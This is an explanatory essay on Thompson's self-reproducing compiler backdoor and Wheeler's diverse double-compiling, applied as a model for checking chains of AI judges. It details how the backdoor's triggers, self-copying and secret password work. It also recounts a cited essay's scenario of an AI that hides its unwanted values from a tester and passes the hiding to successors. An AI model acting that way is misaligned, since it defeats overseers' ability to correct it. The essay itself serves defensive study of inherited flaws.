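# Trusting-trust compiler attacks and diverse double-compiling as models for chains of AI judges

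## How a compiler backdoor reproduces itself, and how AI judges descend from one another

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a program a computer can run. In a trusting-trust attack, a corrupted compiler inserts hidden code into the programs it compiles, including later versions of itself. The hidden code survives from version to version although it appears nowhere in the source code. The attack takes its name from a lecture by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. The best-known remedy is diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds a suspect compiler using an unrelated one and checks that the result is identical to the suspect.

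AI judges can descend from one another much as compilers do. Language models grade other models' answers, the grades help train new models, and some of those new models become graders. A hidden flaw in one judge might pass to its successors, and a judge of unrelated descent might expose it. How far the comparison with compilers holds depends on the details of both mechanisms.

### Why a compiler needs its predecessor

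Programmers write source code, the human-readable text of a program. A processor cannot run that text, so a compiler translates it into an executable, a file of machine instructions. The compiler is itself a program with its own source code, often written in the language it translates. The most famous example is the C compiler, which is written in C. Building a new version therefore requires a working C compiler, which in practice is the previous version. Only the first C compiler had to be built another way, for instance with a compiler for an older language.

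Let C(s, c) be the executable produced when the compiler executable c compiles the source code s. A reviewer reads s, but the result also depends on c, which was itself produced by an earlier compiler, and so on back to the start. Source code review therefore relies on the assumption that c adds nothing of its own. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls an executable "corrupted" if it does not correspond to its supposed source code, and "maliciously corrupted" if someone caused the mismatch on purpose.

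In the early 1970s, two US Air Force officers saw how an intruder could exploit this dependence. In *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, Karger and Schell (1974) looked for weaknesses in Multics, an early time-sharing operating system, and asked how an intruder could make a hidden entry point, or trap door, last. People reading the source code can't see a trap door placed in the executable, but the next recompilation removes it. At MIT, Karger and Schell had put a trap door in one Multics procedure. When they learned that the procedure was due to be recompiled, they put another in a different procedure just before the update.

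Most of the Multics supervisor was written in PL/1, so an intruder could alter the PL/1 compiler to add a trap door whenever it compiled part of the supervisor. Since the compiler was itself written in PL/1, "the trap door can maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled". Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their other penetrations, an expense they thought trivial for a foreign agent. They added in a footnote that the trick works just as well in an assembler, the simplest kind of compiler.

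### Thompson's three stages

Thompson built a self-reproducing compiler backdoor and described it when he accepted the Turing Award in October 1983, as the programmer Russ Cox recounts in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a post on his blog, research!rsc. The printed lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), credits the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics whose title Thompson could no longer find. The critique was evidently Karger and Schell's report. The lecture has three stages.

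It begins with a student pastime, writing a program whose output is its own source code. Programmers now call such a program a quine. research!rsc gives one in Python that fits on a line:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The string `s` holds a template of the whole program, with a gap, `%r`, where the string itself belongs. The print command fills the gap with the string and prints the complete program. Thompson's attack relies on the fact that another program can easily write a quine, and that a quine can contain any amount of extra text, which it copies along with the rest.

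A compiler can contain information that its source code does not. C programmers write `\n` for the newline character, and the part of the compiler's source that handles this amounts to the rule "on reading `\n`, return `\n`". The rule is circular because it doesn't include the character number for a newline. It works because the executable that compiles it already contains that number. A developer who wants to add `\v` for the vertical tab can't start with a circular rule, because the existing executable rejects `\v` as illegal C. The developer instead writes the number itself, 11, compiles the source, installs the result as the official compiler, and then replaces the 11 in the source with the circular rule. From then on, each new executable gets the number from the one that compiled it, even though this part of the source no longer includes it. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning'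 program as I have seen". This example is harmless, but a backdoor can persist by the same mechanism.

The last stage puts the pieces together with two insertions into the compiler.

- The login insertion acts when the compiler meets the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. The resulting executable accepts the user's real password and also one that the attacker has chosen. On its own, this insertion would sit in the compiler's source, where even a casual reader would become suspicious.
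- The self-insertion acts when the compiler meets its own source. It adds both insertions to the new compiler executable. Here the quine does its work, since the added code has to include a full copy of itself.

The sequence of versions then runs as follows, with c0 as the last honest compiler.

| Step | Executable used | Source compiled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c0, clean | compiler source with both insertions | c1, corrupted |
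| 2 | none | the attacker deletes both insertions from the source | clean source |
| 3 | c1 | clean compiler source | c2, corrupted |
| 4 | c2 | clean compiler source | c3, corrupted, identical to c2 |
| 5 | c3 | clean `login` source | `login` with the secret password |

After step 2, both sources are clean, so a reviewer who reads every character will find nothing wrong. Recompiling does not help either, because the only available compiler puts the insertions back. In the notation above, the same clean source s has two stable executables, a clean one, c, with C(s, c) = c, and a corrupted one, c\*, with C(s, c\*) = c\*. Which of them is on the machine depends on the history of earlier compilations, not on the source.

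This defeats a check that many compiler makers run routinely. In the compiler bootstrap test, a developer compiles the compiler with itself twice in a row and confirms that the last two executables match. The test catches many accidental errors, but Wheeler points out that a maliciously corrupted compiler can pass it, and steps 3 and 4 show how. Other obvious remedies shift the problem to another compiler. A customer who insists on source code and compiles everything personally still needs a compiler, and a program in an interpreted language needs an interpreter that somebody had to compile.

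Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have picked any program that handles other programs, even processor microcode, and that such flaws are harder to detect at lower levels.

### The original code, run again

For decades the attack was known from a three-page paper with schematic figures. At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox then asked, and Thompson sent him a file containing 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. According to research!rsc, the code was finished by June 1975, within a year or so of the Air Force report.

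The code works on lines of text as the compiler reads them. If a line matches `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, which occurs in the source of `login`, the code appends a few instructions that let in anyone who types the password `codenih`. To identify the compiler's own source, it looks for three particular lines in succession and counts the matches, because one of the lines is too common to identify the source by itself. After matching all three, it writes a copy of itself at the end of the file. It does nothing if the user has asked to see the intermediate text, where the extra lines would show.

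Cox ran the backdoor on an emulated Unix of the period. The uncorrupted compiler produced an executable of 10,724 bytes from clean source, and the corrupted compiler produced one of 12,918 bytes from the same source. The first corrupted executable differed from the one it produced in six bytes, only because each contained the name of its source file, and one more round of compiling removed the difference. Cox then installed the corrupted compiler, rebuilt the compiler and `login` from clean sources, and logged in as the system administrator with `codenih`.

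Accounts disagree on whether the attack was detected. Thompson let the PWB group at Bell Labs copy the corrupted compiler. Wheeler writes that the attack was never detected. Cox, drawing on many later tellings, reports on research!rsc that the group noticed the compiler growing each time it compiled itself, and eventually broke the backdoor's reproduction and ended up with a clean compiler. The growth came from an extra zero byte, which Thompson called "just a bug". Thompson recalled in 2023 that the group broke the backdoor without finding out what it was. Cox's account is later and more detailed than Wheeler's, and it fits Thompson's recollection. So the group probably noticed a symptom of the attack, caused by a bug in how the backdoor copied itself.

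### What the attack depends on

Wheeler divides the attack into triggers, payloads and non-discovery. A trigger is the condition under which the hidden flaw acts, such as the line from `login`. A payload is what the flaw then does, such as letting in `codenih`. A useful attack needs at least two triggers, one for the harm the attacker wants and one for propagation into the next compiler. Non-discovery means that the victims notice nothing before, during or after the attack. According to Wheeler, Thompson's demonstration also altered the disassembler, a tool that displays an executable's instructions in readable form, so that somebody who used it to inspect the executable would still have missed the added code.

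All of this makes the attack fragile, in Wheeler's term. A trigger may act when it should not, which risks exposure, or fail to act when it should. A maintainer could have disabled Thompson's login insertion just by renaming the variable `namep` in the source of `login`. Rewording one of the three lines in the compiler would have disabled the self-insertion, and the next recompilation would have accidentally produced a clean compiler.

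Wheeler warns defenders not to take much comfort from this fragility. An attacker can install many narrow triggers and payloads so that some survive any given change, and can use the access they provide to plant new ones. Programmers may also mistake a malfunctioning attack for an ordinary compiler defect and work around it. But each extra trigger raises the risk of discovery, so Wheeler expects attackers to concentrate on important compilers. The fragility matters for the comparison with AI because a flaw that depends on exact text has to survive changes to that text, while a flaw in a trained model has to survive further training.

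A loosely similar attack has occurred outside the laboratory. In August 2009 a Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified a virus, later named Induc, in the programming environment Delphi. According to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, the virus adds its code to the source of a standard library file, compiles that file, and deletes the altered source but leaves the compiled library. Every Delphi program built on the machine from then on contains the virus. Running such a program on another machine with Delphi infects that copy too. F-Secure's *0wn1ng Delphi* (2009) adds that infected programs try to restore the infection if they no longer find the virus's backup file.

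The day after Kaspersky, the security company that runs Securelist, added detection for Induc, the virus was among the 70 most common malicious programs in its data. It had infected a popular media player, a messaging client and several Trojans that steal bank data, whose creators had evidently compiled them on infected machines. The oldest infected files dated from late 2008, and Securelist estimated that the virus went undetected for about a year. Securelist's explanation is that Induc did nothing except copy itself, so antivirus software had no other behaviour to detect. Securelist doubted that criminals would adopt the method, but two years later a variant did carry a payload. Lipovský (2011), in *Win32/Induc.C*, found that it downloaded other malware, including a password stealer, and noted that the original virus appeared to draw on Thompson's paper.

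The Induc virus modifies a library that the compiler links into programs, and it spreads when people run those programs. Wheeler cites it as proof that attacks on compilers are no longer academic, and says that it modifies the compiler itself, which is not strictly accurate. Induc can survive without any compiler compiling its own successor. It still confirms that a flaw in the tools can reach thousands of products whose makers wrote clean source code, and that a flaw is hard to find when it does little besides reproduce.

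### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or approves the outputs of other models, for evaluation or as a training signal. A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To use the model as a judge, a developer gives it a question, one or more answers and grading instructions. The developer may then take the verdict from a score the model writes, or compare the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", which stand for the two answers.

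A reviewer can read a judge's grading instructions, much like source code, but can't read its weights in the same way. A reviewer who studies the instructions learns what the judge is supposed to reward, but can still be wrong about what it actually rewards. A flaw in the weights may be planted, meaning that a person or a model put it there on purpose, as Thompson did in a compiler. It may also be spontaneous, meaning that it arose from ordinary training without anyone intending it, such as a preference for longer answers. Compilers have spontaneous flaws too, but a trusting-trust attack is planted by definition.

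One model can shape the next in three ways, and real training often combines them.

One AI judge descends from another most directly when the developer copies the old model's weights and trains them further. The new model starts with everything the old weights encode, and keeps it to the extent that the further training doesn't change it.

A developer can also train the new model on the old model's outputs, which is called distillation. The old model writes answers or worked examples of grading, and training makes the new model more likely to produce the same tokens. In a fuller version, the new model is trained to match the old model's probabilities for every possible token at each step. The new model may start from different weights.

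The way that gives judges their special role is training on verdicts, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The model in training produces several answers to a question, the judge says which is better, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make answers of the preferred kind more probable. Often the developer puts a further model in between, a reward model, that assigns each answer y a number r(y). The developer fits these numbers so that they reproduce the judge's choices under the rule

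P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

and then trains the new model to produce answers with a high r. A small calculation shows how a judge's flaw gets into this signal. Suppose that the judge, faced with two equally good answers, picks the longer one 73 times in 100. The rule then fits only if the longer answer has a reward about one unit higher, since 1 / (1 + e^−1) is roughly 0.73. Training on that reward pushes the new model towards length on every question, including questions that the judge never saw.

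Verdicts carry much less information from a judge to its successor than weights do. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, and the judge chooses only among answers that the model in training has produced. The judge cannot write its own code into the successor the way Thompson's compiler could.

### A small chain of judges

Here, a lineage is a line of models, each built with weights, outputs or verdicts from earlier ones. The following invented example is simpler than any real development process, but it contains each kind of link.

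| Judge | Starting weights | Trained on outputs of | Trained on verdicts of |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | a base model | people | people |
| J2 | a new base model | people | J1 |
| J3 | J2 | J2 | J2 |
| K | another developer's base model | people | people |

J1, J2 and J3 form one lineage. J1 is linked to J2 only through verdicts, while J2 is linked to J3 in all three ways. A flaw that begins in J1 therefore has to reach J2 through verdicts, which carry less information than the other links, before it can pass to J3 by any of the three. K has received nothing from J1, J2 or J3, so it is roughly like an unrelated compiler used to check a suspect one. Its base model may still be related to theirs, however, since two developers may have trained on much of the same text.

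To behave like Thompson's attack, a flaw in J1 would have to distort J1's verdicts on some answers, which corresponds to the login insertion. It would also have to make J2 distort its own verdicts in the same way when J2 serves as a judge, which corresponds to the self-insertion. This mapping is an extrapolation, since neither Thompson nor Wheeler discusses AI judges.

It is doubtful that a judge's flaw does the second job, copying itself into the next judge. J1's verdicts affect how J2 answers questions, but J2 may not grade as J1 did. A model that has learned to write long answers may not prefer long answers when it compares the work of others. In the compiler, the self-insertion code guarantees the copying, and Cox's listing shows how. In a chain of judges, the training process would have to do the copying, and nobody has designed it to copy a flaw that arose spontaneously. Only experiments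 can settle how often such flaws are copied.

### From compilers to self-building AI

*Is a Self-Iterating AGI Vulnerable to Thompson-style Trojans?*, an undated essay also posted as a question on an online forum, was an early attempt to apply Thompson's problem to AI. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, rather than AI judges. It considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "seed AI", a system that understands itself well enough to design an improved version, which then designs a better one still. The essay describes both compilers and such systems as an existing function f that takes in some material S and produces a new function, which will process the next material. In a compiler, S is source code and f is the machine code; in AI, S would be the training data and the network's architecture, and f the trained model.

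The essay then imagines a tester, D, that asks the AI, M, which futures it values. M gives an appalling answer, and D demands a correction in the next version. M helps make that version, so it can either actually change the values or arrange for the next version to hide the old values from D and pass the hiding on to later versions. The essay concludes that people would have no real way to find out which M had done, even if later models gave satisfactory answers forever.

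That is an argument from analogy, with no experiment behind it, and the essay limits it to systems that fit the description. To fit it, M has to understand its own training well enough to plant a lasting disposition in a successor, whereas Thompson had the compiler's source and needed 99 lines. The essay is also too pessimistic about the original case. It holds that anyone with a suspect compiler can only discard the whole system and rebuild from nothing, although Wheeler had published a detailed alternative, with a proof, in 2009. M also controls far more of its successor than J1 does of J2, as do the self-modifying coding agents on which Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, have since tried out a version of Thompson's attack.

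## Diverse double-compiling: procedure, proof and assumptions

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) can check a suspect compiler by using an unrelated one, so its user does not have to throw away the whole system and start again. The steps are simple, but the result is meaningful only under certain conditions, which Wheeler sets out exactly in his proof. Those conditions determine how much of the method could carry over to AI judges.

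### From a mailing list to a dissertation

On 23 November 1998 Henry Spencer, a programmer, proposed the idea behind diverse double-compiling in a few sentences on a mailing list about open-source software. A 1970 book's exercise for finding compiler defects had inspired him. Since the 1980s, others had suggested compiling a suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler to remove a hidden flaw. According to Wheeler, none of them pointed out that the result could match the original executable bit for bit.

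That detail lets anyone who has the source code use the procedure to test an executable already in circulation, not just to produce a clean one. Several people can run the test independently with different compilers. Without that detail, all users who want protection would have to rebuild the compiler themselves, and they would end up trusting the second compiler instead of the first.

For some years no one put the idea into practice. In 2004 a contributor to the mailing list of GCC, a widely used free C compiler, wrote, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), first presented at a security conference in December 2005, gave the method its name, an informal justification and a first demonstration. The paper covered only compilers that compile themselves. The 2009 dissertation extended the method to compilers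 built by a different compiler, added a formal proof, and reported tests of the method on GCC and on a deliberately corrupted compiler.

### The two compilations

DDC involves five files, or six counting the trusted compiler's source, which the tester may never see. The dissertation names the five as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cA | the executable of the compiler under test |
| sA | the supposed source code of cA |
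| cP | the parent: the executable that supposedly compiled sA into cA |
| sP | the supposed source code of the parent |
| cT | the executable of the trusted compiler |

The word "supposed" matters, because a trusting-trust attack makes at least one of these claims false. The dissertation also writes compile(s, c) for what appeared above as C(s, c), the executable that results when c compiles s. DDC then consists of two compilations and a comparison:

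1. stage1 = compile(sP, cT)
2. stage2 = compile(sA, stage1)
3. Check whether stage2 = cA, bit for bit.

Neither the suspect executable cA nor its parent runs during these steps, so a flaw hidden in either cannot take effect.

Many developers release a compiler that has compiled itself, so that it benefits from its own latest optimisations. The parent and child compilers then have the same source, sP = sA, so the tester compiles that source twice.

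Thompson's attack is a case of this kind. Suppose a tester applies DDC to Thompson's corrupted compiler, whose source s is clean. The trusted compiler contains none of the attack's code, so stage1 is a clean build of s. Stage1 then compiles s into the clean stable executable c, for which C(s, c) = c. The tester compares c with the executable on the machine, which is the corrupted c\*. In Cox's rerun of the attack, the clean and corrupted executables differed in length by 2,194 bytes, so the comparison would have failed immediately.

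### Why different compilers can lead to the same file

DDC does not require two different compilers to produce the same executable from the same source. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, agrees with the common objection that they never do, but treats it as a misconception about what DDC requires. Two correct C compilers will almost certainly turn a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 into different executables, but both executables must print 4 when run.

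A compiler is a program whose output is another executable. Stage1 and the parent cP come from different compilers, so their bytes differ. But both come from the same source, sP, so they should behave alike and produce identical files when they compile sA.

| | Claimed history of cA | DDC | The two results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First compilation | cP = compile(sP, an earlier compiler) | stage1 = compile(sP, cT) | different bytes, same behaviour |
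| Second compilation | cA = compile(sA, cP) | stage2 = compile(sA, stage1) | same bytes |

The trusted compiler may generate code for a different kind of processor. If it generates code for a Motorola 68000 and sP describes a compiler for Intel processors, then stage1 runs on a Motorola machine but, like cP, generates Intel code. The 2005 paper says at one point that stage1 must also be identical to cA, which Wheeler corrects as a typing error.

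DDC compares bits because comparing behaviour is far harder. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. If such a procedure D existed, someone could write two programs that each apply D to the pair, then act differently if D declares them equivalent and alike if D declares them different, so D would be wrong. Testers can sometimes tolerate small differences, such as a compilation time stored in a file, but they then have to show that an attacker could not have exploited the difference, which Wheeler warns can be extremely difficult.

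He meets the same obstacle when he considers extending DDC to computer chips. DDC needs an exact test of equality and a known correct result to compare against. Real chips have small accidental defects, so a strict equality test would raise false alarms, and contracts often forbid chip designers from seeing exactly what the finished chip should contain.

### The regeneration check

Before starting DDC, a tester should repeat the claimed history of cA and check that it produces cA again. For a compiler that compiles itself, this means confirming that compile(sA, cA) = cA, which is essentially the compiler bootstrap test.

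Wheeler likens this regeneration check to the control in an experiment. If the tester cannot reproduce cA even with cA's own parent compiler, something that affects the build is missing or uncontrolled, perhaps a compiler option or library version. The tester could not then interpret a later mismatch in DDC. Wheeler found that regeneration often fails because many organisations do not record enough information to repeat their own builds. Passing the check is not evidence against an attack, however, because Thompson's corrupted compiler would also pass.

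### Proof 1: a match means that executable and source correspond

The first proof in the dissertation shows that if stage2 = cA, then cA exactly corresponds to sA. By this Wheeler means that the executable does what the source specifies and nothing more, less or different. Apart from definitions, the proof rests on two assumptions:

- cT translates sP accurately.
- sP describes a compiler which, once accurately compiled, translates sA accurately.

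The first assumption implies that stage1 does what sP specifies. The second implies that any compiler that does what sP specifies will translate sA accurately. Stage2 is stage1's translation of sA, so it corresponds exactly to sA. If cA is bit-for-bit identical to stage2, then cA also corresponds to sA.

The argument does not depend on where cA came from. An attacker may have tampered with cA, its parent or a distant ancestor, at any time and by any method. If the two assumptions hold, a match still rules out hidden code in cA. The tester does not need to guess what the attacker did, which is a large advantage over methods that look for known signs of an attack.

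### Proof 2: an honest compiler must match

The first proof would hold even if no compiler ever passed the test, and the test would then be useless. The second proof shows that a compiler with an honest history always passes. Its main assumptions are:

- cT translates sP accurately, as before.
- cP, the parent, exactly corresponds to sP.
- cA really is the result of compiling sA with cP.
- sP is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA, meaning that every faithful build of sP produces the same output from sA.

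The first two assumptions imply that stage1 and cP are both faithful builds of sP. The last assumption implies that they produce the same output when they compile sA. Stage1's output is stage2 and cP's output is cA, so stage2 = cA.

This proof does not require sP to describe a correct compiler. If sP contains a bug that garbles part of sA, stage1 and cP both have the bug and produce the same garbled executable. The files match, but the first proof no longer applies, because the compiler that sP describes does not translate sA accurately. To draw the first proof's conclusion, a tester therefore needs grounds for trusting the parent's source as well as the trusted compiler.

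A short third proof covers the case in which an earlier compiler, the grandparent, built the parent. If the grandparent translated sP accurately, the parent corresponds to sP. This correspondence is one of the second proof's assumptions.

Wheeler used a theorem-proving program, Prover9, to find the three proofs, which run to 19, 30 and 10 lines, and a separate program to check each step. Because contradictory assumptions can prove anything, he used a third program to confirm that the assumptions of each proof are consistent. *David A. Wheeler's Page on "Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling"*, a companion page to the dissertation, adds that between 2010 and 2014 he showed all but one of the assumptions to be independent of the others. These checks leave little doubt that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but evidence is still needed that the assumptions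 hold for a given compiler on a given machine.

### What the tester has to rely on

In DDC, calling a compiler "trusted" means only that the tester has justified confidence that it contains no triggers or payloads that would affect the check. The trusted compiler, cT, may be slow, incomplete, full of bugs and unsuitable for everyday work. It may even contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor does not affect how it compiles sP, the one program it has to compile.

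The trusted compiler, cT, must support every language feature that sP uses, including any non-standard extensions. If it lacks one, the tester can rewrite parts of sP beforehand, with a program or by hand. This rewriting counts as part of cT and needs the same trust. Confidence in cT usually comes from its differences from the suspect compiler, such as separate authors or an earlier date. An attacker who did not know which compiler the tester would choose would have to plant matching flaws in many compilers.

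The determinism requirement applies to the parent, which must write the same file every time it is given the same source and settings. A compiler can fail this requirement if it uses random numbers, sorts items by memory addresses that vary between runs, or lets the timing of parallel tasks affect its output. Testers can often fix this by controlling the inputs. GCC, for instance, lets the user set the starting value for its random numbers.

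Portability means that the parent's output must not depend on anything its programming language does not specify. Wheeler illustrates this with a C program that reads a whole number and adds one. Given 5, the program prints 6 whichever correct compiler built it. Given 2147483648, it may print different results when built with different compilers, because that number is far above the range C guarantees for the program's integer type. The program is therefore portable for only some inputs. DDC requires the parent to be deterministic and portable for only one input, sA, and does not require either property of the trusted compiler.

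The tester also relies on the computer and operating system that run DDC, the program that compares the files, and how the tester obtains cA and the source code. An attacker who controls the suspect machine could keep the corrupted compiler on disk but supply a clean copy to anyone who reads the file. Wheeler advises shutting such a machine down and reading its disk directly. The attacker could also keep a clean compiler on disk and have the machine swap or alter it when the compiler runs. To counter this, a tester can treat the operating system and the other tools involved as part of the compiler under test, but the tester then needs their source code too.

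Testers will rarely have formal proof of any of this. A pass with an unproven trusted compiler is therefore, as Wheeler puts it, "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one". Repeating DDC with other trusted compilers and other machines strengthens the evidence.

### What a mismatch shows

If stage2 and cA differ, at least one assumption of the second proof is false, but the mismatch alone does not show which one. An attacker may have replaced cA or corrupted its parent. The tester may also have used the wrong compiler option or the wrong version of sP, or the parent may store the compilation time in its output.

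A mismatch does not even prove that cA departs from its source, because the first proof does not work in reverse. Somebody may have added unused bytes to the end of cA, or compiled sA with a different honest compiler. In either case cA does exactly what sA specifies but still fails the test. A tester who finds a mismatch has to find the cause of the difference between the two files, and for a large compiler this can take longer than the rest of the procedure.

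### Two innocent defects in a small C compiler

Wheeler first tried DDC on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc). He compiled version 0.9.20 with GCC, used each version to build the next, and treated the executable of version 0.9.22 as the suspect. GCC also served as the trusted compiler. The regeneration check succeeded, but DDC produced a mismatch. After much effort, Wheeler traced it to two causes, neither of them malicious.

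The first was a mistake with negative numbers. Intel processors can store a constant between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four. tcc checks whether a number fits the short form by cutting it down to one byte and comparing the result with the original. For a negative number, this works only if the compiler that built tcc restores the minus sign correctly before the comparison. GCC did this, but tcc 0.9.22 did not. As a result, a copy of tcc built by tcc sometimes failed to use the short form and wrote six-byte instructions where a copy built by GCC wrote three-byte ones.

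The longer instructions had the same effect, but the files differed. In the proofs' terms, an ancestor of cA had not translated its source accurately. Wheeler discovered only after tracking down the defect that Bellard's project already listed it among its known problems.

The second cause was two unused bytes. When tcc stores the number 0.0 in its most precise format, it uses ten bytes but reserves twelve. Its source code never set the last two, so their values depended on the environment. A tcc built by GCC wrote eleven zero bytes followed by a nonzero byte, while a tcc built by tcc wrote twelve zeros. No program reads those two bytes, but their variation violated the assumption that the parent is deterministic and portable.

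After Wheeler changed the source in both places and repeated the procedure, the files were identical. The usual regeneration check had not revealed either defect, presumably because the compiler reproduced the same faults each time it compiled itself. DDC can thus expose accidental faults that the regeneration check misses.

The demonstration was weaker as a test of security. The trusted compiler, GCC, was a different program from the suspect, tcc, but it had also built the first compiler in the chain that produced the suspect. A GCC with a backdoor aimed at tcc could have corrupted both the chain and the check in the same way.

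### A corrupted compiler and a large one

A member of Wheeler's dissertation committee asked for a test on a malicious compiler. Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, a compiler verification researcher. One was correct, and the other carried out a trusting-trust attack. Both compiled a factorial program into identical code, and both passed the compiler bootstrap test. They differed on a small login program that was supposed to return "this is the correct login". When compiled with the corrupted compiler, the program returned "incorrect" in place of "correct".

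When Wheeler used clisp, an existing Lisp system, as the trusted compiler, stage2 matched the executable of the correct compiler but not that of the corrupted one. Where stage2 differed from the corrupted executable, it had 8 lines and the corrupted executable had 277. The extra lines contained copies of the compiler's own source and the text of the login program, which the compiler compared with its input. No legitimate compiler needs to check for a login program, so Wheeler could tell that the difference was malicious. A professional attacker would hardly have left such readable evidence, but the mismatch did not depend on how readable it was.

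The third demonstration tested DDC at scale. Aaron Hatcher, a colleague of Wheeler's, first tried to apply DDC to the GCC executables that come with Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. He failed, even with help from Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, because the Fedora project had not recorded everything needed to rebuild them. Wheeler therefore built his own executable of GCC version 3.0.4 to test. He chose Intel's commercial compiler, icc, as the trusted compiler because icc and GCC had different owners and licences, so they were unlikely to share much code. Three newer versions of GCC were unsuitable because icc could not easily compile them.

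The first attempts again ended in mismatches. GCC stores the name of its build directory inside its own executable, so both builds had to use the same directory name. A less obvious problem was that the build procedure copied a supporting library, libiberty, from one stage to the next, contrary to GCC's documentation, which said that everything was recompiled at each stage. The finished compiler therefore contained code produced by two different compilers. Once Wheeler forced the library to be rebuilt, all seven files of the compiler matched, including the main one of 6,247,750 bytes.

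The result shows that DDC works on an industrial compiler with a trusted compiler from another company. It did not clear any copy of GCC then in use, because Wheeler had built the suspect compiler himself. The test also did not cover the assembler, the linker (which joins pieces of compiled code), the standard C library or the operating system. Wheeler points to an application of DDC beyond his own experiments, to GNU Mes, a small Scheme interpreter and C compiler intended for building other software from a minimal starting point.

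In all these cases, comparing the builds took no skill, but getting them to match when nobody had attacked anything was hard because it required finding the cause of every differing byte.

### Correspondence is not harmlessness

DDC shows that an executable corresponds to its source code, but not that the source code is harmless. After a match, reviewers still have to read the source code, but they don't have to read the machine instructions, which would take much more work.

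In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding telemetry calls, which report data automatically, to the programs it compiled. It did so by default and with little documentation. Wheeler gives this as an example of behaviour that DDC could not typically detect, because if a compiler's source contains instructions to add such calls, an executable that adds them corresponds to the source.

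Source code can also mislead the people who read it. In 2003 an unknown attacker tried to slip two lines into the source of Linux. They used a single equals sign, which changes a value in C, where a reader would expect the double equals sign that compares values. The developers examined the lines because their change-tracking tools had reported a discrepancy. Wheeler recommends tools that reformat source code before a review and others that flag confusing constructions, but DDC does not help detect misleading source code.

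A match also applies only to the files the tester compared. Another copy of the compiler with the same name and version number may be corrupt. Wheeler proposes that organisations with access to the source code run DDC and publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that identify a file) so that users can check their own copies.

Reviewing the source of the compiler under test is not enough either, because the parent compiler's source can carry an attack. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which the attacker adds self-reproducing code to version 2's source and removes it from version 3's. If the maker builds version 3 with version 2, version 3's executable is corrupted even though its source is clean.

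Suppose a tester now runs DDC on version 3, with the source of version 2 as sP. The trusted compiler faithfully translates the malicious code along with the rest, stage1 inserts it into stage2, and stage2 matches the corrupted executable. The first proof does not apply, because sP no longer describes a compiler that translates sA accurately. To catch the attack, a reviewer has to read the source of version 2 as well. Wheeler advises examining every change to the source and running DDC on each release before anyone uses it to build the next.

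## The case for checking AI judges against an unrelated lineage

If an unrelated compiler can expose a flaw that another compiler has inherited, an unrelated AI judge might do the same for another judge. At best, judges would share the chief strength of diverse double-compiling (DDC), and anyone who plants a flaw in one judge would have to plant the same flaw in every other judge that a tester might use. Wheeler considers extending DDC to operating systems, microcode and chips, but not to trained models, so the following application to AI judges is an extrapolation from his work.

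### From source code to training recipes

An AI judge's counterpart to source code is its declared training recipe, which specifies the starting weights, the training data, the grading instructions, and the training program with its settings. The recipe includes a slot for a parent judge but doesn't specify which one, much as source code doesn't specify which compiler will translate it.

| In DDC | Among AI judges |
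|---|---|
| cA, the compiler under test | the judge under test |
| sA, its supposed source code | its declared training recipe |
| cP, the parent compiler | the judge whose verdicts trained it |
| sP, the parent's supposed source code | the parent's declared training recipe |
| cT, the trusted compiler | a judge of unrelated descent |
| compile(s, c) | train(s, j): carry out recipe s with judge j in the parent's place |

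The recipe is called "declared" because the developer may have recorded it wrongly, left something out or lied. A harmful example in the training data is part of the recipe, just as malicious code can be part of a compiler's source. Both builds would include it, so comparing them would not reveal it.

In DDC, the trusted compiler has to give the parent's source code the same meaning as the original compiler did. The closest counterpart for judges is that both apply the same grading instructions. The check is strongest where those instructions leave the least room for taste. Any two competent judges should agree on which answer has the correct sum, but two honest judges may differ on which answer is more engaging, just as two correct C compilers may differ on a number too large for its type.

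### A second opinion and a double build

A tester can use an unrelated judge for a second opinion or for a double build, and only the double build has the structure of DDC. For a second opinion, the tester has the unrelated judge grade the same items as the suspect judge and looks for differences between the verdicts. For a double build, the tester retrains the suspect's parent on the unrelated judge's verdicts, uses the retrained parent in place of the old one to train a new successor, and compares this successor with the suspect.

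| | Second opinion | Double build |
|---|---|---|
| What the unrelated judge does | grades the suspect's items | helps train a new parent for the suspect |
| What the tester needs | access to both judges | both recipes, their data and starting weights, and two training runs |
| What the tester compares | the two judges' verdicts | the suspect and the rebuilt successor |
| What a difference may mean | a flaw in either judge, or honest disagreement | an inherited flaw, an inaccurate recipe, the unrelated judge's own preferences, or chance in training |

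A second opinion is closer to an older technique, N-version programming. Several teams write the same program independently, the versions run side by side, and a voting program accepts the majority output. According to Wheeler, an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that when one version failed on an input, other versions were more likely than usual to fail on it too. For example, two programmers may both make mistakes on an unusually complicated part of the specification.

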